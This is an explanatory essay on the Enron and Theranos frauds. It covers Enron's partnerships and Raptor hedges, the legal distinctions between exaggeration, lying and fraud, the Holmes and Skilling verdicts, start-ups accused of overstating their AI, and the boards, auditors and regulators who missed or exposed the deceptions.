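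JEDI also inflated Enron's profits. It owned 12 million Enron shares, and when their price rose, Enron counted part of the gain as its own income. Accounting rules generally forbid this, because otherwise a company could report a profit whenever investors became more optimistic about it. The auditors' papers show that Enron recorded $126 million this way in the first quarter of 2000. When the shares fell a year later, Enron did not record its part of the loss, which was about $90 million.

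### LJM and Fastow's double role

In 1999 Fastow set up two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, to do business with Enron, and ran them himself while remaining Enron's chief financial officer. LJM1 started with $16 million. Investors including banks and a teachers' pension fund promised $394 million to LJM2. Enron's board approved the arrangement despite the conflict of interest. When Enron sold something to LJM, Fastow should have wanted a high price as Enron's finance chief and a low one as LJM's manager.

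Fastow's subordinates had to negotiate against him. At the end of 1999, Enron wanted LJM2 to hold some investment certificates briefly before passing them to another buyer. LJM2 apparently asked for a fee of $1 million or more, and Enron's negotiator offered $100,000. Fastow then called to complain that the negotiator was bargaining too hard. Enron's treasurer confronted Fastow, and LJM2 accepted the $100,000.

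Fastow was also paid on both sides. According to Enron's *Form 8-K* (2001), a filing with the SEC, LJM's managers were entitled to annual fees and a share of the profits, and Fastow received more than $30 million. Fastow had told the board he would not benefit from the Enron shares in LJM1's first deal. In March 2000, while Enron was negotiating an end to that deal, his family foundation invested $25,000 in a partnership with an interest in the deal. About two months later, the foundation received $4.5 million.

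Enron sold assets to LJM when it could not find another buyer in time, often just before the end of a quarter. In December 1999 it sold LJM2 a 75% stake in a company that owned a power plant under construction in Poland. LJM2 paid $30 million, and Enron recorded a gain of about $16 million. Three months later Enron and another of its partnerships bought LJM2 out for $31.9 million. Enron later bought back five of the seven assets it sold to LJM in the second half of 1999. LJM made a profit on all seven, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. If Enron had promised in advance to protect LJM from losses, the deals were closer to loans than sales. Powers and colleagues found some evidence of such promises in three cases, but also plausible innocent explanations.

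One of the seven sales shows how a small deal with LJM could let Enron record a large mark-to-market profit. Enron owned 65% of a company building a power plant at Cuiabá, Brazil. In September 1999 it sold LJM1 a 13% stake, with a seat on the board, for $11.3 million. Enron then took the position that it no longer controlled the company and so could mark to market part of a contract to supply the plant with gas. This added $65 million to its income over two quarters. The plant ran into serious technical and environmental problems, yet Enron bought the stake back in 2001 for $14.4 million. One employee recalled Fastow saying there had been a clear understanding about a buyback, while others gave different reasons for the repurchase. If the employee was right, LJM1's money was never at risk and Enron should not have booked any of the $65 million.

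### A hedge made of Enron's own shares

The partnerships did more damage through hedging. The owner of a risky investment hedges it by paying an outsider to cover the loss if it falls in value.

Enron bought shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, for $10 million in 1998. By May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. Enron marked the shares to market, so their rise had increased its reported profit and any fall would reduce it. An agreement barred Enron from selling before the end of the year, and insuring such a large holding against a fall with a truly independent party would have been extremely expensive, if anyone had been willing.

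Fastow and a colleague arranged for an entity under LJM1 to provide the insurance. The entity promised to buy Enron's 5.4 million Rhythms shares at $56 each if Enron chose to sell, which could cost it up to $302 million. It had $3.75 million in cash and about $80 million in Enron shares to pay for this. Vincent Kaminski, who led Enron's research group, later calculated a 68% chance that the entity would fail to pay what it owed.

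Suppose a similar entity holds $100 million of Enron shares and promises to cover Enron's losses on another investment, which then loses $60 million. If Enron's share price has held up, the entity can pay, and Enron reports a $60 million gain on the hedge that cancels the loss. If Enron's shares have halved, the entity has only $50 million and cannot pay the full $60 million. The hedge fails when Enron's shares are falling too, which is when another loss would hurt the company most. Even when the entity can pay, it pays with shares that came from Enron, so Enron's shareholders still bear the loss.

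There was a fair chance that the investments and Enron's shares would fall together, because several of the investments were in technology companies and enthusiasm for technology had also lifted Enron's shares. According to the SEC, Enron's share price rose from $54 to $67 on one day in January 2000, when the company presented its telecommunications plans to analysts.

### The Raptors

In 2000 Enron and LJM2 set up four larger entities, known as the Raptors, to hedge more of Enron's investments. LJM2 put $30 million into the first one as the outside money. Enron supplied shares and rights to shares with a market value of about $537 million.

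Under an unwritten understanding, the entity would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. To provide that money, Enron paid the entity $41 million for the right to sell it Enron shares at $57.50 each, when the market price was $68. The purchase was, on its face, a bet that Enron's own shares would fall. LJM2 collected its $41 million in August, less than four months after the entity started. It had recovered its investment and made $11 million before the hedging began, so it had little left to lose and little reason to object to what Enron did next.

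Documents suggest that Enron and Fastow agreed on many of the hedges in mid-September 2000 but dated them August 3. Shares in Avici Systems, one of the companies whose stock they were hedging, had reached a record $162.50 on August 3 but fell to about $95 by mid-September. The earlier date allowed Enron to offset nearly $75 million of losses that had already happened. Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why the two sides chose August 3. The two sides seem to have used a single date partly to save the accountants work.

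The third Raptor was even more fragile. It protected Enron against a fall in the shares of New Power, an electricity retailer that Enron had created, but its main asset was rights to those same shares, so when the price fell, it owed more and had less to pay with. New Power went public in October 2000 at $21 a share, and by mid-November the price was below $10.

Some people at Enron understood the problem from the start. Notes for a board committee meeting in May 2000 describe the first Raptor this way: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility." In other words, Enron would keep the risk, but its reported profits would look steadier.

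The Raptors turned what would have been a pre-tax loss of $176 million in the last quarter of 2000 into reported earnings of $286 million. Over the five quarters to September 2001, Enron reported pre-tax earnings of about $1.5 billion, excluding the final cost of closing the Raptors. Without them, the figure would have been $429 million.

By the end of March 2001, the Raptors were $504 million short of what they owed Enron. Enron should have recorded this shortfall as a loss. Instead, it propped up the Raptors with more than $800 million of contracts for its own shares and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million. This postponed the problem for six months, but Enron's share price kept falling and was down to $27 by the time Enron closed the Raptors on September 28.

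### The restatement

On October 16, 2001, Enron announced a $544 million after-tax loss from closing the Raptors and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Of that reduction, $1 billion corrected a basic accounting error. Enron had issued or promised shares to the Raptors in return for IOUs and had counted the IOUs as an increase in equity. It should not have done so, because a company that gives out shares for an unpaid IOU has not yet received anything.

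On November 8 Enron announced that it would also restate its accounts back to 1997, which means replacing figures it had already published. It now accepted that it should have consolidated Chewco, JEDI and the LJM1 entity that hedged the Rhythms shares. Powers and colleagues gave these figures for the full years:

| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction in net income | Increase in debt | Reduction in shareholders' equity |
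|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million | $258 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million | $391 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $248 million | $685 million | $710 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $99 million | $628 million | $754 million |

The reductions in net income add up to $508 million, or about 19% of what Enron had reported for the four years. Enron's own filing also included some smaller corrections and part of 2001, which brought the total to $586 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. The debt figures are year-end balances, and much of the same debt appears in all of them, so adding them together would count it more than once.

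The restatement understates how misleading the accounts had been, because it corrected them only for the entities that Enron admitted it should have consolidated. It added $628 million, or about 6%, to the $10.2 billion of debt that Enron had reported for 2000. It did not reverse the nearly $1.1 billion of earnings that the Raptors had produced on paper. Enron had taken a $710 million pre-tax charge against those earnings, but Powers and colleagues thought it might have been more correct to reverse all of them.

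### Which parts broke the accounting rules

The rules allowed mark-to-market accounting for energy trading and the use of special-purpose entities. But Chewco and the Rhythms entity broke the rules because they had too little outside money at risk. Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, both came to accept this, and that the $1 billion of added equity was an error.

In a smaller matter, Enron also broke the rule that income from guaranteeing a loan must be spread over the life of the guarantee. In December 1997 Chewco paid Enron $10 million for such a guarantee, and Enron booked all of it that month. A few months later Enron relabelled most of the annual fee it received for managing JEDI as a "required payment", and booked $25.7 million at once for fees due up to 2003. Powers and colleagues doubted that this was proper, since Enron could hardly have done the work already.

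The Raptor hedges are more open to argument, because Andersen approved them at the time. Powers and colleagues thought the hedges appeared to violate several rules or raised serious questions under them, partly because LJM2 had already taken its money out. Fastow told LJM2's investors in April 2001 that their return was not at risk from the hedges. Powers and colleagues found no clear answer in the accounting standards on whether Fastow controlled the LJM partnerships so completely that Enron should have consolidated them too.

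Following the rules would not have been enough to inform investors. If Chewco had found a real outside investor with $11.5 million, Enron could have legally kept the same debt off its balance sheet, and shareholders would have been no better able to see it. Enron's published reports described the LJM partnerships' transactions in considerable detail, but so obscurely that readers could not work out what the deals were for or how much Fastow was making from them.

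### The California power market

In 2000 and 2001 California had severe electricity shortages, rolling blackouts and very high wholesale prices. Drought and a badly designed market were partly responsible, but Enron and other companies also exploited the shortage. Enron's traders did so by deceiving the organisation that ran the state's power grid. When too much electricity was due to flow along a line, the grid operator paid companies to relieve the congestion. Enron's traders collected these payments by scheduling flows that did not relieve it. They also bought power in California, sent it out of the state on paper, and sold it back as imported power to avoid a price cap. Timothy Belden, who ran Enron's trading in the western states, pleaded guilty to conspiracy.

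Few regulators oversaw Enron's trading business. According to the House Committee on Government Reform, the federal agency that oversees trading in commodity contracts exempted energy derivatives from its rules in 1993, including its rules against fraud. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, such as gas. Congress widened the exemption in December 2000, during the California energy crisis, and extended it to online trading platforms like Enron's.

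Enron's trading in California hurt the people and businesses that paid for electricity, whereas its false accounts hurt its investors and lenders. The trading profits were also real, since customers paid them in cash.

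## Exaggeration, self-deception, lying and fraud

The managers of Theranos and Enron made many false or misleading statements. Some were lies, some may have been sincere, and a few of the most misleading were literally accurate. People tend to call all of these fraud once a company has collapsed. To tell them apart, it helps to ask what the speaker believed and how the listener was likely to act on the statement.

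### Where the lines fall

Suppose a founder is raising money for a company that makes batteries.

Suppose a founder tells investors that her battery is the most exciting in the world. This is exaggeration, which lawyers call puffery, and it is harmless because it contains nothing that anyone could check or sensibly rely on. But the surrounding words can turn puffery into a claim of fact. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own, but became a misleading claim of fact beside advertisements comparing the chain's sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the claim affected what customers bought.

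She then predicts sales of a million batteries next year. If she believes it, she isn't lying, even if she has no good reason to. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about when investors can sue over opinions, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it proves wrong. But investors assume that an opinion has some basis. If her engineers have told her that the factory can make only 10,000 batteries, she misleads investors by leaving that out.

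Self-deception can make a reckless forecast sincere. In *Self-Deception Unmasked* (2001), the philosopher Alfred Mele explains it as biased treatment of evidence, in which someone who wants a thing to be true discounts signs that it is false and looks for signs that it is true. Our founder might blame each of five failed tests on a faulty test rig. One way to tell whether she believes her claims is to watch what she does in private, such as whether she puts the battery in her own car. The law limits self-deception as an excuse. If she thinks the battery is probably dangerous and deliberately avoids finding out, courts can treat her as if she knew, under the doctrine of wilful blindness.

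Next she says that BMW has had her battery in its laboratory since March. That is true, but BMW tested it in April and rejected it. Such a misleading truth, or half-truth, can be as unlawful as a false statement. Saying nothing about BMW would usually be different, because the Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* (2024) that silence alone does not break the SEC's rule against misleading statements. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Silence can still show a lack of candour, because candour means volunteering what the other person needs to know.

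An investor asks the head of a company how long its battery lasts, and she says ten years because it sounds good. She has never measured the battery's life and doesn't care whether her answer is right. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this bullshit in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). Unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it, a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Her answer might be correct by luck. Most American appeals courts accept this kind of recklessness as enough for a civil suit over securities fraud, but a criminal conviction for fraud generally requires proof that she meant to deceive.

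A company leader lies when she says something she believes is false and wants the listener to believe it. Suppose she says a battery passed its safety test when the report says it failed. She is lying if she knows it failed, but mistaken if she misread the report and believes it passed.

A lie becomes criminal fraud when someone tells it to get another person's money or property and the lie is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor or customer would want to know the truth. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Neder* (1999) that federal wire fraud, the crime of using electronic communications to defraud, requires materiality. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the victim lost money. In *Kousisis* (2025), the Court upheld the conviction of a painting contractor who had lied to win public work, even though he argued he had done the painting properly.

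Exaggeration, self-deception, lying and fraud differ in kind rather than degree. If the founder lies to an investor about her age, she probably hasn't committed a crime, but her accurate remark about BMW could help convict her of fraud.

### Some hard examples

In January 1975 Bill Gates and Paul Allen offered a computer maker called MITS a version of the programming language BASIC for its new machine. They described it as available, but they hadn't written it yet. They wrote it in about two months, and it worked when Allen demonstrated it at the company's office. By the test above they had lied. But MITS saw the program run on its own computer before signing a contract, so it risked very little by believing them. Founders who defend the motto "fake it till you make it" usually have something like this in mind. Theranos faked its demonstrations, so its investors didn't have the protection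 that MITS had.

Steve Jobs's first public demonstration of the iPhone, in January 2007, is harder to judge. The journalist Fred Vogelstein later reported that the prototypes often crashed, that engineers had worked out an order of tasks that a phone could usually get through, and that they had set the display to always show full signal. The demonstration misled the audience about how finished the phone was, though Apple did deliver the phone it had shown. Customers could not buy one until June, when reviewers could also try it, but some investors had already acted, as Apple's shares rose about 8% on the day of the demonstration.

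In 2018 the truck maker Nikola published a video of its electric truck "in motion", which was true but misleading, because the truck was rolling down a hill. When critics exposed this in 2020, the company replied that it had never claimed the truck was moving under its own power. A jury convicted the founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud in 2022 over a wider set of claims to investors. President Trump pardoned him in March 2025.

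In September 2001 Kenneth Lay told Enron employees that he had recently been buying the company's shares. Prosecutors said that over two months he had bought about $4 million of shares and sold about $24 million back to the company, and that he hadn't mentioned the sales. Lay said he had needed the cash to meet demands from his lenders. That might explain why he sold, but what he told employees was still misleading.

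### The split verdict on Holmes

After seven days of deliberation, Holmes's jury convicted her on four counts, acquitted her on four and could not agree on three, according to the ABA Journal. Prosecutors had dropped another count during the trial. Each count of wire fraud concerned a particular payment or message.

| Count | Charge | Who was involved | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conspiracy | investors, 2010 to 2015 | guilty |
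| 2 | Conspiracy | patients, 2013 to 2016 | not guilty |
| 3 | Wire fraud | Alan Eisenman, about $100,000 in 2013 | no verdict |
| 4 | Wire fraud | Chris Lucas, $5.3 million in 2013 | no verdict |
| 5 | Wire fraud | Bryan Tolbert, $4.9 million in 2013 | no verdict |
| 6 | Wire fraud | Brian Grossman of PFM, $38.3 million in 2014 | guilty |
| 7 | Wire fraud | Lisa Peterson, for the DeVos family, $100 million in 2014 | guilty |
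| 8 | Wire fraud | Daniel Mosley, $6 million in 2014 | guilty |
| 9 | Wire fraud | a patient | dropped |
| 10–12 | Wire fraud | patients | not guilty |

The judge declared a mistrial on the three undecided counts, and the prosecutors later dropped them. So Holmes was neither convicted nor acquitted of defrauding those investors. All three had invested in 2013, while the three guilty verdicts were for investments in 2014. Jurors don't have to give reasons, but the evidence about the later investors was probably more specific. Peterson, for instance, had received written forecasts of a $230 million profit for 2015.

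Holmes's acquittals on the patient counts do not mean that the blood tests worked. Juror Wayne Kaatz said afterwards that the jury had seen the patients as one step removed from her. She had spoken to investors herself, so jurors could compare her words with what she knew. Balwani ran the patient-testing laboratory, and the Ninth Circuit noted evidence linking him to the inaccurate results and to buying advertisements in Arizona. That may be why his jury convicted him on the patient counts.

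### What Holmes believed

One of Holmes's lawyers told the jury at the start of her trial that failure is not a crime. Holmes later testified for seven days, saying that she had believed in the technology, her staff had misled her about how well it worked, and she had been describing what Theranos would become. She had never sold a share, which is unusual for someone committing fraud. If jurors had accepted that she believed what she told investors, they would have had to acquit her, because someone who believes a statement does not intend to deceive by making it.

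The jury seems to have accepted part of this. Kaatz said the jurors thought that Holmes still believed in her technology, but they convicted her anyway. Those two judgments are consistent. Holmes could sincerely believe that her machine would one day run every test, but she could hardly have deceived herself that Pfizer had written the report when she had added its logo herself.

Holmes's explanations mostly concerned her motives. She said she had added the drug companies' logos to show that the work was done in partnership with them, and wished she had handled it differently. She said Theranos kept quiet about the commercial analysers because its modifications to them were trade secrets. That is a respectable reason for silence, but it does not explain telling an investor that Theranos made all its own analysers, as the SEC alleged she did. She also testified that Balwani had abused and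 controlled her, which he denies, but said he had not forced her to make the statements to investors.

The good-faith defence covers much less than people who invoke "fake it till you make it" tend to assume. It can excuse a founder's forecast about the product, but it can excuse a false statement about what the product does today or who has tested it only if the founder believed that statement too.

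### The appeal, the sentence and the request for clemency

Holmes's appeal was mostly about what evidence the jury should have heard. Robert Weisberg, a Stanford law professor, described her claims as "fine points of evidence law", according to The Mercury News' *Theranos fraudster Elizabeth Holmes loses her appeal* (2025). Her lawyers argued, for example, that former employees had given expert opinions while testifying as ordinary witnesses. Nguyen and the other two judges agreed that some of the testimony was expert opinion, but held that any error was harmless. They also held that jurors could see the federal inspectors' report on the laboratory, because it was relevant to Holmes's knowledge and intent.

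The judges also found that the trial judge, Edward Davila, had erred in ordering $452 million in restitution without considering whether the investors' shares still had any value after the fraud came to light. The error made no difference, because the investors had lost everything they put in.

In March 2026 Davila cut Holmes's sentence by a year, to ten and a quarter years. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Theranos Fraudster Elizabeth Holmes' Sentence Reduced by 1 Year* (2026) reprints much of the order. A new sentencing guideline allows a reduction for defendants who did not personally cause "substantial financial hardship". Davila applied it despite the size of the fraud, reasoning that hardship depends on what the victim can afford. The investors had confirmed in writing that they could bear a total loss, and prosecutors could not identify one who had suffered hardship. Davila noted that Holmes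 had still not accepted responsibility, and wrote that the reduction did not diminish "the enormity of Holmes's crimes".

In 2025 Holmes asked the Trump administration to commute her sentence, which would shorten it without erasing the conviction. The request was still under review in January 2026, according to ABC News' *Elizabeth Holmes asks Trump administration to commute her prison sentence* (2026). In September 2026 the Bureau of Prisons gave her release date as February 22, 2030, after a stay in a halfway house, according to WPXI's *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will transfer to halfway house in 2027* (2026).

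### The convictions of Skilling and Lay

Skilling and Lay both testified at length. They told the jury that Enron had been a sound company, that Fastow had stolen from it, and that bad publicity had then set off a panic among its lenders and trading partners. The judge told jurors that they could treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which made it harder for either man to argue that he had not known what his subordinates were doing.

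The jury convicted Skilling on 19 of 28 counts: one of conspiracy, twelve of securities fraud, five of making false statements to auditors and one of insider trading. It acquitted him on nine other counts of insider trading. It convicted Lay on all six counts it considered, and the judge, sitting without a jury, convicted him on four more about his personal bank loans. Lay's death voided his convictions, so the verdicts against him show only what the jurors and the judge concluded.

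Skilling's case reached the Supreme Court because prosecutors had used a broad theory for the conspiracy count. They argued that he had conspired to commit ordinary fraud and also to deprive Enron and its shareholders of his "honest services", a phrase from a 1988 law that doesn't define it. Justice Antonin Scalia complained in 2009 that the law would seemingly cover an employee who phones in sick to go to a ball game.

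In *Skilling v. United States* (2010) the Supreme Court narrowed the honest-services fraud law to cover only bribes and kickbacks. Prosecutors had never alleged that Skilling took either, so this part of their case failed. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the invalid theory had affected the verdict, although people sometimes say that it overturned his conviction. In 2011 the appeals court upheld all 19 convictions, finding that the theory had not affected the verdict because the evidence of a conspiracy to commit securities fraud was overwhelming. After *Skilling*, an executive who puts his own interests ahead of the company's commits honest-services fraud only if there is a bribe or kickback. Prosecutors can still charge him with ordinary fraud if he deceives investors.

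### "Legal fraud" and money that lasts

Bethany McLean, the *Fortune* journalist who questioned Enron's share price in March 2001 and later co-wrote a book about the company, has used the phrase "legal fraud" for much of what Enron did. Though contradictory if taken literally, the phrase is a good name for misleading people with accounts that follow the rules. Enron could have done this with Chewco by finding a real outside investor.

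An executive who uses permitted accounting to give investors a picture he knows is false may still be committing fraud. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of three accountants although expert witnesses had testified that their work met professional standards. The judges treated compliance with those standards as strong evidence of good faith, but not as a complete defence.

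McLean has also argued that a visionary and a fraudster may differ mainly in whether the money lasts. This argument has some merit, because ambitious founders make similar promises and nobody can know at the time which will come true. People remember a founder's early claims as vision if investors keep funding the company until the product works, but if the money runs out first, lawyers investigate and go through the founder's emails. Our idea of what a fraudster is like comes from the companies that ran out of money and were investigated.

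Whether a company runs out of money is a poor test of its leaders' honesty. Dishonest leaders can keep a company solvent, and many founders who run out of money, or see that they will, admit it and aren't generally considered fraudsters. Stewart Butterfield closed his online game Glitch in 2012 and offered to return what was left of the investors' money. They told him to keep it and try something else, which became the messaging company Slack. Jeffrey Katzenberg and Meg Whitman shut down the video service Quibi in 2020, about six months after its launch, publicly conceded that the idea might not have been strong enough, and returned some of the money.

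Theranos was running out of cash in late 2013, and Holmes kept it going by telling investors things that weren't true. If the miniLab had then worked, she might well have escaped prosecution, but she would still have deceived Mosley about the Pfizer report. After the verdict, an FBI official, Craig Fair, said she had chosen "fraud over business failure", according to the Department of Justice. That seems a better distinction than McLean's, because Butterfield faced much the same choice and told his investors the truth.

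### Start-ups accused of faking AI

The same tests apply to "AI-washing", which means overstating how much a product or business relies on AI. The SEC brought its first cases under that name in March 2024, against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. They settled for a combined $400,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete users' purchases on any website. In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud, and the SEC sued him. Prosecutors alleged that he raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate's AI completed purchases without human help except in unusual cases. They said the true automation rate was effectively zero, and that hundreds of workers in a Philippine call centre were placing the orders by hand. They also alleged that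 Saniger restricted employees' access to the automation figures and called them a trade secret.

Using people behind the scenes isn't deceptive in itself. Start-ups often do a job by hand while they learn to automate it, and some tell their investors so. The case against Saniger depends on what he told his. If he believed the software would soon take over, that would excuse a forecast, but not a false figure for the orders it was already completing. The figure would also be material, because software can handle a thousand more orders at little extra cost, while a call centre has to hire more people. In 2022 the news site The Information reported that people had handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions by hand during the previous year. That supports the charges, but it allows for an automation rate of up to 40%, rather than "effectively zero", and it doesn't establish what Saniger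 knew or intended. The prosecutors' account remains an accusation unless a jury convicts him or he pleads guilty.

Builder.ai, a London company that offered to build apps with the help of an AI assistant called Natasha, collapsed in May 2025. It had raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported in 2019 that the company, then called Engineer.ai, was exaggerating its use of AI. But the company failed because of its finances. New managers cut the revenue figure for 2024 from about $220 million to about $55 million, and a lender then seized most of its cash.

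Bloomberg reported that Builder.ai and an Indian company, VerSe, had billed each other similar amounts for years. Companies that do this can both report higher sales without either gaining money. VerSe denied wrongdoing. Prosecutors in New York asked Builder.ai for financial records in 2025, but that request was not a charge, and the company's insolvency does not establish that it committed fraud.

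The best-known story about Builder.ai, that its chatbot Natasha was really 700 Indian engineers, is probably wrong. It spread online after the company collapsed. The software writer Gergely Orosz repeated it, then corrected it after talking to former employees. They told him that the company had a real AI team and that its many developers were building customers' apps, much as they would at any outsourcing firm. If they are right, the more serious question about Builder.ai's honesty is whether its managers knew that the revenue figures they gave investors were wrong.

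## Who could have found out, and who did

Holmes and Fastow each had to get their claims past people whose job was to check them. Some of those people knew too little to ask the right question, while others had much of the information they needed in their files and did nothing with it.

### The boards

By 2014 Theranos's directors included two former secretaries of state (George Shultz and Henry Kissinger), a former defence secretary, two former senators, a retired admiral and General Mattis. One of the senators, Bill Frist, had been a heart surgeon, and another director, William Foege, had led the federal Centers for Disease Control. None of them had run a clinical laboratory. Mattis testified that he had believed Theranos was testing patients' blood on its own machines. Holmes controlled the votes, so the directors could not have removed her. But any of them could have asked how often the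 Edison failed its quality-control checks, and resigned if she refused to answer.

An earlier board came closer to stopping Holmes, according to *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou's book about the company. Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, joined the board in 2006. He knew no more about blood testing than Kissinger did, but he noticed that the revenue Holmes kept forecasting from drug companies never arrived, and he asked to see the contracts. Holmes told him the lawyers were reviewing them. Tevanian left under pressure in 2007. The next year two executives warned a director that the sales forecasts were unrealistic, and the board decided to replace Holmes as chief executive. She talked the directors out of it in a meeting of about two hours, then fired both executives.

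Enron's directors understood finance well. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school, and another member was a chartered accountant. The Senate subcommittee found that the board still waived Enron's conflict-of-interest rules for Fastow three times in 1999 and 2000. The directors received the first proposal by fax three days before a special meeting held by telephone. In one hour they approved it and also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. Several later said they had relied on an accounting firm's opinion that the deal was fair, but the firm delivered that opinion two months after the vote.

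The directors then relied on safeguards that hardly existed. They believed Skilling was reviewing every deal between Enron and Fastow's partnerships, but Skilling testified that nobody had required him to. The audit committee reviewed the deals once a year, for 15 to 30 minutes. In 2000 it worked from a single sheet that described each of eight transactions in ten words or fewer. Enron's approval forms contained much more information and were only a few pages long, but no committee member ever asked for one. In May 2000 managers told the board's finance committee to expect a return of about 18% at LJM2, one of Fastow's partnerships. That October LJM2 gave its investors a figure of 69%. One director, Robert Belfer, received LJM2's sales memorandum in the post and threw it away without reading it.

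Herbert Winokur, who chaired the finance committee, told the Senate that nobody could blame directors for failing to fix problems that others had hidden from them. He had a point, since managers did not tell the board, for example, that the Raptors had run into trouble within months. But the board had approved the arrangement that made such problems easy to hide. The directors also say they never knew about one of the four Raptors, although a list they received in February 2001 named all four.

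Enron paid each director about $350,000 a year in cash and shares, more than twice the usual amount at large American companies. Some directors had other financial ties to the company. John Urquhart received $493,914 for consulting in 2000, and Enron and Lay gave nearly $600,000 over five years to a cancer centre that two directors had led. A director with a consulting contract has more to lose by annoying the managers, though none of this proves that anyone kept quiet for money.

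### The auditors

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, collected about $52 million from Enron in 2000, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. Andersen had also helped design the Raptors, so its auditors were checking their own firm's work.

Andersen's partners knew that Enron was a risky client, and put it in their "maximum" risk category in 1999 and 2000. In February 1999 David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, briefed the audit committee from notes saying that many of the company's practices "push limits". Jaedicke did not recall hearing this, but a lawyer for one of Duncan's colleagues confirmed that the notes reflected the discussion. Two years later, fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email summarising the meeting, they discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and described Enron's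 mark-to-market earnings as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep Enron. The following month, at Enron's request, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from his role overseeing the Enron work.

The fees alone don't fully explain this. Andersen took in more than $8 billion a year worldwide, so the firm could have survived losing Enron. Duncan, whose career depended on the account, had much more to lose. When the SEC began asking questions in October 2001, Andersen's staff in Houston shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. In 2005 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction because of faulty jury instructions, too late to save the firm.

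Enron had a compliant auditor, but Theranos went years without any audit of its financial statements, according to testimony by its financial controller, So Han Spivey, who also uses the name Danise Yam. Prison Professors, a website for people facing prison, reported the testimony. Spivey put the company's losses from 2003 to 2015 at $585 million. An auditor would have found the missing revenue. Holmes told PFM, a fund, about $200 million in past revenue, a figure PFM could have disproved with one audited income statement.

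Spivey did not prepare the forecast that showed investors $990 million in revenue for 2015, according to the trade publication CFO. Holmes gave her an estimate of $100 million for the same year, for use by a firm that was helping to price employees' stock options. A low forecast supports a lower share value, which lets employees buy their shares more cheaply. An investor who had asked for both forecasts would have seen the difference.

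### Walgreens, Safeway and the investors

In 2010 Walgreens hired Kevin Hunter, a laboratory consultant, to assess Theranos, but it ignored his warning. According to Carreyrou, Hunter visited Palo Alto with the Walgreens team and asked to see the laboratory, but Holmes refused. She also rejected his proposal for a 50-patient study comparing Theranos's results with those of Stanford's hospital. When a Walgreens executive did get a test result, it was given as "low", "normal" or "high" instead of a number, so nobody could compare it precisely with another laboratory's. Hunter told Walgreens that something was wrong. Holmes complained about him, and Walgreens stopped including him in its calls and meetings with Theranos.

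An executive told Hunter that Walgreens could not risk its competitor CVS signing with Theranos and the technology turning out to be real. The argument had some merit, because missing a real invention could have cost Walgreens far more than a failed pilot. But the study Hunter proposed would have been cheap, and Holmes's refusal to allow it was itself informative. Walgreens later sued Theranos for $140 million for breach of contract, according to Fortune (2021).

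Safeway's former chief executive, Steven Burd, testified that the company relied on Holmes's statements when it signed nearly $400 million in contracts, which included remodelling 969 stores, according to Dark Daily, a laboratory trade publication. Safeway had not yet sold any tests. Investors were also afraid of being left out. Lisa Peterson, who handled the DeVos family's investment, testified that she worried too much checking would upset Holmes and the family would lose its invitation to invest.

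The banks and funds that dealt with Enron often knew more about its arrangements than its shareholders did. LJM2's sales memorandum advertised Fastow's inside access to Enron's information as a reason to invest. Investors who read the memorandum could see the conflict of interest, but they expected to profit from it.

### Regulators, analysts and rating agencies

The Edison fell into a gap in oversight between two federal agencies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews testing devices that manufacturers sell, while the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services oversees laboratories. Theranos used the Edison in its own laboratory rather than selling it, and the FDA had long left such in-house tests largely alone. A laboratory inspector visited in December 2013, but Theranos kept the Edisons in a downstairs room, and Carreyrou reported that Balwani told staff not to enter or leave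 it during the visit.

Enron's regulators had the company's filings, but the SEC's staff had last reviewed one of its annual reports in 1997, before most of the dealings with Fastow. Ten of the fifteen stock analysts who followed Enron still recommended the shares in late October 2001, after the company had announced the Raptor losses. Many of them worked for banks that wanted Enron's business. The main rating agencies kept its debt at investment grade until November 28, four days before the bankruptcy. They also had reason to hesitate, because a downgrade would let lenders demand their money back, which could itself sink the company.

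### How Theranos was exposed

Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, and Erika Cheung were recent graduates when they worked at Theranos. After Tyler complained to Holmes in 2014 about the Edison's results, Balwani sent him a scornful reply. Before resigning, Tyler also used a false name to tell New York State's laboratory regulators how the company handled its proficiency samples, and an official replied that it sounded like cheating. Cheung resigned soon after Tyler did, but George Shultz believed Holmes.

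In February 2015 John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies unreliable medical research, complained in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that Theranos had published almost nothing in peer-reviewed journals. He called this "stealth research". He needed no inside source, because anyone could search the medical literature. But his search could show only that outsiders could not judge the technology, which is also true of many honest start-ups.

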